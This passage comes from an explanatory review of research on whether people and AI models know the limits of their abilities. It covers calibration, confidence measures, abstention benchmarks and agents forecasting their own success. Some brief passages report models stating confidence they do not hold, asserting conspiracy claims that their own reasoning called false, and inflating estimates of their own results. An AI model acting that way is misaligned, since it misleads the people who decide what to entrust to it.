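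Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool that fails in ways a person would not, if they can see the pattern in its failures. People know what a calculator is good for, for example, even though it is nothing like a person. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, which made the pattern relatively easy to notice. In the mathematics experiment, each person saw only one result before revising their estimate and had to infer the others from what they knew about people.

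### Slow learning and carry-over

Biswas and colleagues found that people are slow to correct a bad first guess about an AI's ability, even after seeing many results, and that they carry their impressions over to new tasks. Participants checked grammar, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each. They worked with what appeared to be a single AI, which the researchers had scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. The study included 7,200 rounds in total, and participants saw the correct answer after each one.

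When someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. It may have been a mistake in this experiment, where the researchers set the AI's accuracy separately for each task. But in ordinary use, a model that is good at one thing is often good at others, so some carry-over is sensible, though it is hard to know how much.

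Within each task, participants changed their minds in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. The rule treats an initial belief $b_0$ as if it came from $n_0$ answers the person had already seen:

$$\text{new belief} = \frac{n_0 b_0 + \text{number of correct answers}}{n_0 + \text{number of answers seen}}$$

Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 75% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. She then sees the AI answer ten grammar questions and get three right. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall to 52.5%. If she lowers it only half as much, she ends at about 64%, more than twice the AI's true accuracy of 30%.

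The researchers worked out how firmly each participant held their belief by asking what they would think if the AI's next answer was right and if it was wrong. People are unlikely to answer such questions precisely, and random error in their answers would make learning look slower than it was. The estimated learning rate was between 0.47 and 0.52 of the full Bayesian step under every rule the researchers used to exclude inconsistent answers. Participants probably learned too slowly, but the exact rate is less certain.

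### Knowing oneself or knowing the AI

Biswas and colleagues conclude that whether people hand over a task depends mainly on their beliefs about the AI, and less on their confidence in themselves. This seems to conflict with the 2022 claim that self-knowledge matters most. Biswas and colleagues describe participants as accepting the AI's output, but participants chose whether to use the AI before they saw its answer, so the study tested delegation in the strict sense.

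In a statistical model that included both influences, a ten-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and ten points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. This difference was small, and given the margins of error, the two influences could be equally strong.

More importantly, Biswas and colleagues measured what people act on, while the 2022 claim is about what they would need to know to delegate well. A person can pay most attention to her opinion of the AI even if better knowledge of herself would help her more.

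The two studies also measured confidence differently. In the 2022 experiments, people rated how certain they were about the picture in front of them. Biswas and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their ability to do the task, and used the rating given before they saw each new question. Someone might feel 70% confident about grammar in general, then see a sentence with an obvious mistake, and the rating wouldn't reflect the change in their confidence. The study may therefore understate how much people's confidence in their own ability affects what they delegate.

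Beliefs about the AI could also make more of a difference in the later study, where participants did not know the AI's accuracy, which varied from 30% to 90%. The 2022 participants all knew that the AI was right on 77% of the pictures, so they had little reason to disagree about it.

This variation weakens the 2022 argument that self-knowledge is enough, because someone who delegates whenever she is unsure will also hand over tasks that she is more likely than the AI to get right. People using a general-purpose system need to know which kinds of task it is bad at, and they can't learn that by examining themselves.

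### When people can judge an AI

People can learn where an AI is strong if they see the results and can tell one kind of task from another. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people 60 maths questions with coloured labels. The AI was right 66% of the time on both "blue" and "green" questions, while people were right 78% of the time on blue ones and 23% on green ones. Participants assigned each question to the AI or to another person, so they didn't need to judge their own ability, and then saw whether the answer was right.

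At the end, participants decided who should do ten more questions of each colour. The best choice was to give the AI only the green ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its replies, 55% made that choice and 34% gave it all the questions. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% gave it all the questions. An AI that seems less like a person may therefore be easier to judge, because people are less inclined to assume that it shares their difficulties.

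If the AI answered all 20 questions, it would be expected to get 13.2 right, compared with 14.4 for the best division of questions between people and the AI, and 10.1 for people alone. The two colours of label helped participants group the questions. An insurance analyst would have to group her tasks herself, and she might sort contracts by length when the AI's accuracy depends on something else, such as how many other documents they refer to.

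She also needs to find out whether the AI was right. Where she can't check its work, long use may only teach her how convincing it is. She will notice within minutes if the totals in a spreadsheet it corrected still disagree, but she may never find out that its summary of a contract left out an exclusion unless she reads the contract.

Accurate signs of an AI's confidence could help a person who delegates tasks she can't check. They also show how likely the AI is to be right this time, which past results can't. But in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers believed the wording whether or not it accurately reflected the model's confidence, so a confident tone does harm if that confidence is unreliable. Researchers have to test its reliability for each new model. The readers also saw the wording along with the answer, whereas a person who delegates needs the sign before she hands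 over the task.

Steyvers and colleagues found no clear benefit from expertise, although people who know a subject should be better at spotting wrong answers. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were about as bad at spotting GPT-3.5's errors as everyone else, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.58. However, these were members of the public rating themselves, and they felt they knew few of the topics well, so we can't infer from this result how well a lawyer would judge an AI's answers about contracts.

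Even someone with real expertise would have difficulty deciding what to delegate. The analyst can best judge the AI's letters to clients, because she writes good ones herself. She is least able to judge its reading of the legal clauses she doesn't understand, but she has the most reason to delegate those.

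## Tests of whether AI models know when their answers are right

If the AI's confidence reliably showed when it was wrong, the analyst wouldn't have to judge its reading of a legal clause herself. Researchers can test this by giving a model questions with known answers and comparing its confidence in each answer with whether the answer was right. The image classifier in the 2022 study did well on such a test. But a language model has more than one kind of confidence, and it can do well on the test with one kind and badly with another.

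### Four sources of a confidence figure

An image classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each label it knows, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is 1 unless someone changes it. If a car damage classifier gives raw scores of 4 to "dent", 2 to "scratch" and 1 to "rust", the formula turns them into about 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier's answer is "dent", with a confidence of 84%.

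A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the question is multiple choice, researchers can read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. If the model answers in its own words, the same answer can be worded in several ways, each with its own probability. Asked whether a policy covers flood damage, a model might have a 40% chance of writing "Yes", a 30% chance of writing "It does" and a 30% chance of writing "No". Adding the first two gives its confidence that the policy covers floods, which is 70%. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to deal with this, such as grouping answers that mean the same thing or asking the same question many times.

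The third method is to show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of the token "true". Researchers call this P(True).

Stated confidence is the simplest measure to obtain. The researcher asks the model to write a percentage or pick a phrase such as "somewhat high". This is often the only method that works with commercial models, because many companies restrict access to token probabilities.

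### Why the figures disagree

A token probability is the chance that a piece of text comes next, not the chance that the text is true. The two differ most when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is very likely to follow, whether or not C is right.

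Stated confidence has the opposite weakness, since the model generates it as text and nothing forces it to match the model's internal probabilities. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers told a model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model could repeat the figure, but its token probabilities didn't match it when it simulated tosses. Models also imitate the way people write about confidence. In the study by Michael and colleagues, over 90% of the figures that ordinary chat models stated on one task were multiples of five, compared with under 1% of token probabilities. Multiples of five are too coarse to separate a 96% chance from a 99% chance.

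Instructions can also change what a model states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model asserting conspiracy theories when the developer's instructions called for them, even though it had called the claims false in its written reasoning.

### From overconfident classifiers to language models

Guo and colleagues corrected overconfident classifiers in 2017 with temperature scaling, which adjusts a single parameter, *T* in the formula above. A developer finds the value of *T* that makes the classifier's confidence best fit the results on examples it has not trained on. With *T* = 2, the 84% for "dent" becomes 63%.

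The correction doesn't change any answers, because the highest-scoring label stays the highest. With only two labels, it also keeps the ranking of cases by confidence the same, and with more labels it usually changes that ranking little. So it can fix overconfidence like Tom's in the first section, but not confidence that never varies, like Ruth's.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct, was also a useful guide to whether the models' written answers were right. The researchers then trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it, which is closer to what someone needs when delegating. These predictions worked well on the kinds of question used in training but were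 less well calibrated on new kinds.

Their encouraging results came mainly from base models, which have only learned to predict text. Companies then train these models to follow instructions and give answers that people like, and this training harms calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured this effect in six open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, using exam questions from 57 subjects. The averages below use token probabilities and count the model's confidence in all four options.

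| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Instruction-trained | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Instruction-trained, in chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Most of the harm to calibration comes from the training, but the chat format, which divides the text into user and model turns, also makes calibration slightly worse. The damage varies widely between models. In chat format, the calibration error was 0.11 for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 0.42 for the smaller Gemma 3.

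One likely cause is how developers score answers. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know", so training on such scores rewards guessing. Hu and colleagues blame this kind of scoring in both benchmarks and training. Michael and colleagues add that people who rate answers may prefer confident ones.

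A model's calibration error can rise without the model losing its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that changing the temperature largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human feedback, which suggests that much of the damage was to the level of its confidence. A company with access to token probabilities and past results could make that repair, but a chatbot user can't.

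### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models are more confident in an answer if they appear to have given it themselves. They paired each exam question with each of its four options in turn and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. The option appeared in the model's own earlier turn in one version and in the user's message in the other.

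| Method | Average extra confidence in "own" answer |
|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points |
| Stated phrase | 27 points |

Every model showed the effect with every method. The "up to 26%" in the paper's abstract is close to the average for confidence stated in phrases. The gap was 46 points for one Qwen3 model, but only one to three points for the larger Llama model when it stated its confidence. As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking for a confidence figure.

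This lowered the calibration error, but the test is biased towards anything that lowers confidence. Three of the four options are wrong, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an average confidence of 25% across all four. In ordinary use, the model picks its own answer and might be right 80% of the time, so the same reduction in confidence could leave it underconfident. Lowering confidence also doesn't help someone choose which tasks to delegate, unless confidence falls more on wrong answers than on right ones.

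Other evidence suggests the bias differs between models. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, the prompt presented prewritten answers as the model's own, and only 52% of them were correct. Claude Sonnet 4's average stated confidence was 96%, while that of OpenAI's o3 was 54%. In a related test by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 graded records of bad behaviour by an AI. It was more lenient when told that the AI was another copy of Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of ten.

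### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues published their planned analyses, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

That nine-point gap depends on which questions the researchers chose. To see how difficulty affects confidence, they designed a task called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns the sex of an American and an age that the person has already reached, and estimates the age at which they will die. It then states the chance that its estimate is within one, five, ten or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real chance. For a guess of *k* years and a margin of *r*, it is

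$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age *i* and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that age dies before the next birthday. The sum adds up the chances of dying at each age within the margin.

With a margin of one year, the models stated 34% confidence on average, but their real chance of being right was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 81%, and the real chance was 92%. People are also overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that changes less than accuracy does as tasks get harder or easier.

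The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, their average confidence was 53.5% and their average real chance of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the real chance was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

Some of this advantage may come from memory. The life tables are public, and an AI judge found strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific figures from them in about 71% of their answers. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model, almost never did so, and its calibration error was only 0.04.

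The other question sets show what the hard-easy effect means for dividing work. The table compares five of the models on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and on science trivia.

| Model | Logic: stated | Logic: right | Science: stated | Science: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 36% | 92% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 38% | 95% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 45% | 92% | 97% |
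| o3 | 82% | 97% | 83% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 97% | 95% | 98% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points lower on the puzzles than on the trivia, but its confidence was only six points lower. Someone deciding what to delegate by its stated confidence would have given it both kinds of question, although it failed almost two thirds of the puzzles. The o3 model was underconfident by about the same amount on both kinds, which is much easier to correct. The puzzle results come from only 86 questions because the researchers dropped any that lacked a usable answer from every model.

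### Comparing newer models with a person

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them newer than those in the LifeEval study. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter were calculations and a quarter were about moving objects, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

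Each model answered every question three times and stated its chance of being right. One volunteer also answered all 200 questions, with internet access and one minute per question. The researchers ranked the models and the volunteer by Brier score, where lower is better.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 was 76.0% accurate but had a marginally better Brier score (both round to 0.103). The volunteer's score was 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence.

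These comparisons can mislead because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Even Ruth, who is perfectly calibrated, scores 0.21, which is worse than the random guesser. A fairer benchmark for each participant is the score they would have got by giving their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, which is *a*(1 − *a*) for an accuracy of *a*.

| | Right | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
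|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this measure, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't use, the volunteer comes out ahead. The volunteer's varying confidence cut the score by about half, compared with 44% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The volunteer also had the lowest calibration error, at 0.053. So the two models that beat the volunteer did it by knowing more answers, and there's no sign that they judged their own answers better.

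One volunteer can't represent people in general, and the paper's figures for this volunteer are inconsistent. The accuracy figures for the four kinds of question average 66%, not 70.5%, though the volunteer would come out ahead with either number.

The weaker models' results are more worrying. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better by stating 55% confidence every time. Nearly all of its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and many of the answers it rated highly were wrong. It was one of Google's newest models in the study but did worse than models from the previous generation, so a buyer can't assume that a newer model is better calibrated. Size is a better guide, since the larger model of each generation generally scored better. More reasoning also helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with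 the standard setting, but was slightly worse with high effort, at 0.121.

A participant could do fairly well on this test just by recognising the kind of question. It takes little self-knowledge to see that the colour of a kiosk can only be guessed, and the prompt told the models that 25 means guessing at random. Recognising the kind of question is still useful for delegation, where the first step is often to rule out whole kinds of task. It is harder to tell which of two similar calculations has gone wrong.

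### Estimates before and after a task

Someone deciding whether to give a model a whole batch of work needs an estimate of how well it will do before it starts, so a percentage for each answer comes too late. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article by Bittel, describes a 2025 study by Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues that tested such estimates. People and four families of chatbot predicted how many questions they would get right, did the task, and then estimated how many they had got right. The tasks included answering trivia, predicting American football results and the Academy Awards, and identifying sketches.

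People and chatbots were both overconfident before the test. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates towards their real scores, but the chatbots didn't, and some became more overconfident. Gemini, the most extreme case, predicted that it would identify 10.0 of 20 sketches, identified 0.9, and then estimated that it had identified 14.4.

The researchers tested successive versions of the chatbots over two years, but all of those versions are now old. Gemini's failure on sketches is also weak evidence about its other work. People usually notice when they can't recognise a drawing, but Gemini evidently had no comparable signal on that task.

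The study measured estimates of a total score, so it can't show whether the chatbots could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. But it bears on the 2022 claim, because people there also overestimated their totals, by 8%. Cash and colleagues found that people at least learn something about their performance from doing the task. That helps a person who can try a few examples before deciding whether to delegate the rest.

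### Declining to answer

A model can also act on its confidence by declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions on 41 topics and doesn't let the model search the web. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, answering is worth

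$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

on average, so it should answer only when *p* is above 50%.

Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026. That is about the same as the earlier Mythos 5 and higher than every other Claude model. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

The net score alone doesn't show how well a model knows its limits. A model that never abstained could score 0.57 by getting 78.5% of the questions right and 21.5% wrong. Another could get the same score by answering 57% correctly and abstaining on the other 43%. The second model would be far more useful for AI-led delegation, because every question it would have got wrong goes to a person.

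A separate measure covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and rewards it for abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th on this measure. Its lower rank on this measure may be partly because a model with more knowledge has fewer gaps left, and those gaps may be harder to recognise.

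Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 (max), a newer model released in November 2026, first out of 74 for general ability. Fable 5's results give good reason not to infer from such a ranking that a model abstains when it should. Results for Claude models also can't show how the latest models from OpenAI and Google behave.

### How far AI knows what it knows

The 2022 claim holds best for the kind of confidence it was based on, the scores a trained system gives to a fixed set of options. Base language models answering multiple-choice exams come close to this case. Their instruction-trained versions, which are the ones people use, are much less well calibrated, and the gap varies so much between models that each one needs its own test.

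The best source of confidence seems to depend on how researchers ask. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) was better calibrated than stated percentages for every instruction-trained model in chat format. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, even though the two studies had two Llama models in common. But Michael and colleagues let the models reason first, which distorts token probabilities, and scored only each model's confidence in the answer it had chosen. It therefore makes sense for developers to test the exact prompt their system will use.

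Stated confidence from the best recent models is good enough to help divide questions between an AI and a person, particularly when the questions vary in obvious ways. It is least reliable on kinds of question that are unexpectedly hard for the model, which are the ones a delegator most needs to know about. Records of past results for each kind of task would reveal a gap like GPT-4o's on logic puzzles.

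The evidence doesn't support the general claim that AI knows its limits and people don't. Models and people both show the hard-easy effect, and the one volunteer who took the same test as the 15 models judged their own answers at least as well as the best model judged its own. The contrast found in 2022 was between people and one classifier.

### What question sets leave out

Questions with known answers make self-knowledge easy to score, but they leave out much of what the analyst would want to know. A stated confidence of 80% has a clear meaning for a trivia question, but for a letter refusing a claim, she would first have to decide whether success means, say, that the client understands it, that it is legally sound or that her manager doesn't rewrite it. The model could have a different chance of achieving each.

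Most of these tests also forbid or ignore looking things up. In Bittel's article, Oppenheimer points out that a chatbot asked for the population of London could search the web and be both right and well calibrated. An AI with access to the insurer's files might therefore be better calibrated than a closed-book test suggests, or it might find the wrong file and become more confident in a mistake. In work that takes many steps, more can go wrong after the model has stated its confidence.

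Some judgements at work can't be checked against an answer key. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of specialists used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic judged the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered. A test of factual questions would not reveal these faults, but a researcher would need to know about them when deciding whether to let the model choose the next experiment.

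## Tests of whether AI agents can predict success on long tasks

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Someone who gives an agent a whole job cares less about its confidence in any one answer than about how likely the finished job is to be right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls this likelihood P(IS), for "probability that I succeed".

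The insurance analyst might ask an agent to find out why a year of claim payments doesn't match the accounts. Suppose the job takes 20 steps and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If it never repairs a mistake, its chance of finishing correctly is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If it catches and repairs half of its mistakes, the chance is about 60%. To forecast the result, the agent has to estimate how many steps the job will need and how many of its own mistakes it will catch, because the analyst's request doesn't include either number.

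Luck also limits how accurately anyone can forecast an agent's success. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four scientific tasks and repeated every combination of settings five times. In 42% of cases, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Nobody could predict which runs it would finish, so the best possible forecast is a probability.

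The analyst needs the forecast before the work starts, as she does with a batch of questions, because a later forecast can only help her decide how carefully to check the result.

### Forecasts before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to software projects. A typical solution alters about 107 lines of code across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted every task. For each model, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before each attempt, it could read the task and the existing code. Afterwards, it could also read the patch, the changes the first agent proposed.

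| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Average forecast** | | | |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

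Tasks this hard would produce some overconfidence anyway, because models' confidence falls too little as questions get harder. But the agents' forecasts were less accurate than predicting each agent's average success rate for every task, which a company could estimate from past results. The agents' best Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.31 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5. Using the averages would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

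An average can't rank tasks, but the agents' forecasts could barely rank them either. For all three models, the forecast made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the one made afterwards, even though the earlier forecast was based on less information. This difference could easily be chance, since the margin of error for GPT-5.2-Codex's score runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because all three attempted the same 100 tasks.

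Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one example, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting, which the agent couldn't look up. After reading a tidy-looking patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

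The reviewers could read code but not run it, so that they couldn't see the test results. A developer's own agent can usually run the program, so it might notice failures that these reviewers missed.

### What a search for bugs adds

Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to look for faults in the patch before giving an estimate, instead of judging whether it was correct. This lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 percentage points and about doubled the cost per task.

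One patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how hunting for bugs can help. The patch was meant to make search results include a book's identifier from another collection, so it added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches from its database. An ordinary reviewer saw a small change that matched how the program treats other identifiers, and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later part of the program picks which fields go into the reply, and that nobody had added the identifier there, so the program would fetch it and then drop it. That reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance, and it failed.

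Lower estimates help someone tell good patches from bad ones only if they fall further for the bad ones, as with confidence in single answers. Kaddour and colleagues measured the drops for good and bad patches separately.

| Model | Drop on working patches | Drop on failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

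After the bug search, GPT-5.2-Codex simply became more pessimistic about everything. Rescaling its original estimates to fit past results would have taken less work and given a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For the other two models, the search seems to have found real faults, but there were too few successes for either difference to be statistically reliable (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The search can also miss faults. In another of the paper's examples, a reviewer looked for bugs, found only "minor concerns" and gave an 85% chance of success to a patch that failed.

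A second model's prediction is not a reliable check on the first. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

### Confidence during the work

An agent that noticed it was failing could stop and ask for help. Kaddour and colleagues therefore had a forecaster read the record of each attempt when it was a quarter, half and three quarters complete. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimated chance of success fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which is below the model's true success rate. The other two models' estimates fell by 20 points each.

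These doubts gave almost no warning of failure, because they were about as strong on attempts that succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 46 points on its successes and 38 points on its failures. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64. For the other two models, a rule that stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted successful attempts about as often as failing ones.

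Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a different trend. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 tasks from another software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and asked them to estimate their chance of success after each use of a tool. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. Barkan and colleagues also got their estimates from the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an outside reader of the agent's record.

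The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Their estimates were therefore most informative fairly early and got worse after that. Reasoning models had no advantage over chat models here, although they were clearly better calibrated at estimating lifespans.

### When failure costs money

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act sensibly on their forecasts. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result before the next offer.

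Half of the contracts, on average, were for tasks the model could do and half were for tasks it couldn't. Its expected profit per contract is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s - f)$$

dollars, where *s* is the share of feasible contracts it accepts and *f* is the share of infeasible ones. A model that accepts everything earns nothing on average, and so does one that declines at random. Perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract.

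GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) had learned by the fifth contract to accept only about half of the offers, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. Since declining offers at random earns nothing, its estimates must have contained useful information from the start, which it could not profit from while it accepted nearly everything. Like Tom in the first section, it could rank its tasks but initially set its threshold for accepting them too low, and failures led it to raise that threshold.

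Every model remained overconfident, forecasting an average chance of success above 50% even after failing half the time. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose rationally given their beliefs, but that those beliefs were wrong. Similarly, people in the 2022 experiments handed over the pictures they felt less sure about but misjudged which ones they would get wrong.

The evidence for rationality is of uneven quality. The models nearly always accepted a contract when their stated chance was above some threshold and declined it otherwise. That is a real regularity, although a model that writes its estimate and its decision on the same line could hardly contradict itself by accident. Barkan and colleagues also worked out how much each model must value money. At the threshold *p*, a rational agent with wealth *w* doesn't mind whether it accepts, so

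$$p\,[u(w+1)-u(w)] = (1-p)\,[u(w)-u(w-1)]$$

where *u* is the value it places on its wealth. They report that *u* always rises with wealth, as it should. But the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1, because if one of the two differences is positive, so is the other. It would have been true of a very foolish agent.

The researchers also found that the models were cautious about risk, which partly offset their optimism. The instructions may explain some of this caution, since they told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A delegator could give the same instructions, but they won't work on every model, and they didn't work on GPT-4.1. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning because a reasoning model might have solved the task before giving its forecast.

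### Training an agent to forecast

These studies tested agents as their developers had released them. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained them to forecast. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and by now old open model, and played text-based games that involve household chores or shopping. At every step, the agent stated its confidence *c* that it would eventually succeed. Once the outcome *Y* was known (1 for success, 0 for failure), it earned a reward for each forecast of

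$$1-(c-Y)^2$$

If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is $1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$, which is highest when *c* equals *p*. The agent therefore can't gain by overstating or understating its chance of success.

In the household game, four versions of this training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But the agent succeeded only about 20% of the time, and much of the improvement came from a drop in its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

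Discrimination improved less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. At the first step, when the agent had chosen an action but not yet seen its result, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent gave an estimate of 50% at this point every time, so its estimates could not distinguish the tasks it would complete from those it would fail.

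Hathidara then asked whether the gain came from identifying hard tasks or from identifying attempts that were going badly. Comparing several attempts at the same household task removes the effect of difficulty, and on that comparison the trained agent was no better than before training. Its gain on household tasks therefore came from learning which tasks it would fail. In a second game, TextWorld, the trained agent also got somewhat better at telling in the first few steps which attempts would fail.

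For delegation, knowing which tasks will fail is more useful than spotting a bad attempt, because the analyst has to choose what to delegate before there is any attempt to judge. Spotting a bad attempt would help her decide when to step in.

A forecast can also seem strong just because it tracks how long the agent has been running. In Hathidara's tests on recorded games, training raised AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, presumably because an agent still playing after many steps is probably stuck. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and output length, the trained forecasts still scored between 0.63 and 0.81. Whether the method works for large models on office tasks or software is an open question.

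### Handing work to a weaker model

Wiedmann and colleagues tested whether AI agents delegate well. They gave agents built on three Qwen3.5 models a set of specialist models to work with. For one task, 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy, the available specialist was AstroSage-8B, an older and smaller model. It got 67.1% of the questions right, while a Qwen3.5 model answering on its own got 96.7%.

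The agents used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. They lost about 28 points by delegating work they could have done themselves. On medical questions, the agents used a weaker specialist, BioMistral-7B, in every run and adopted its answers.

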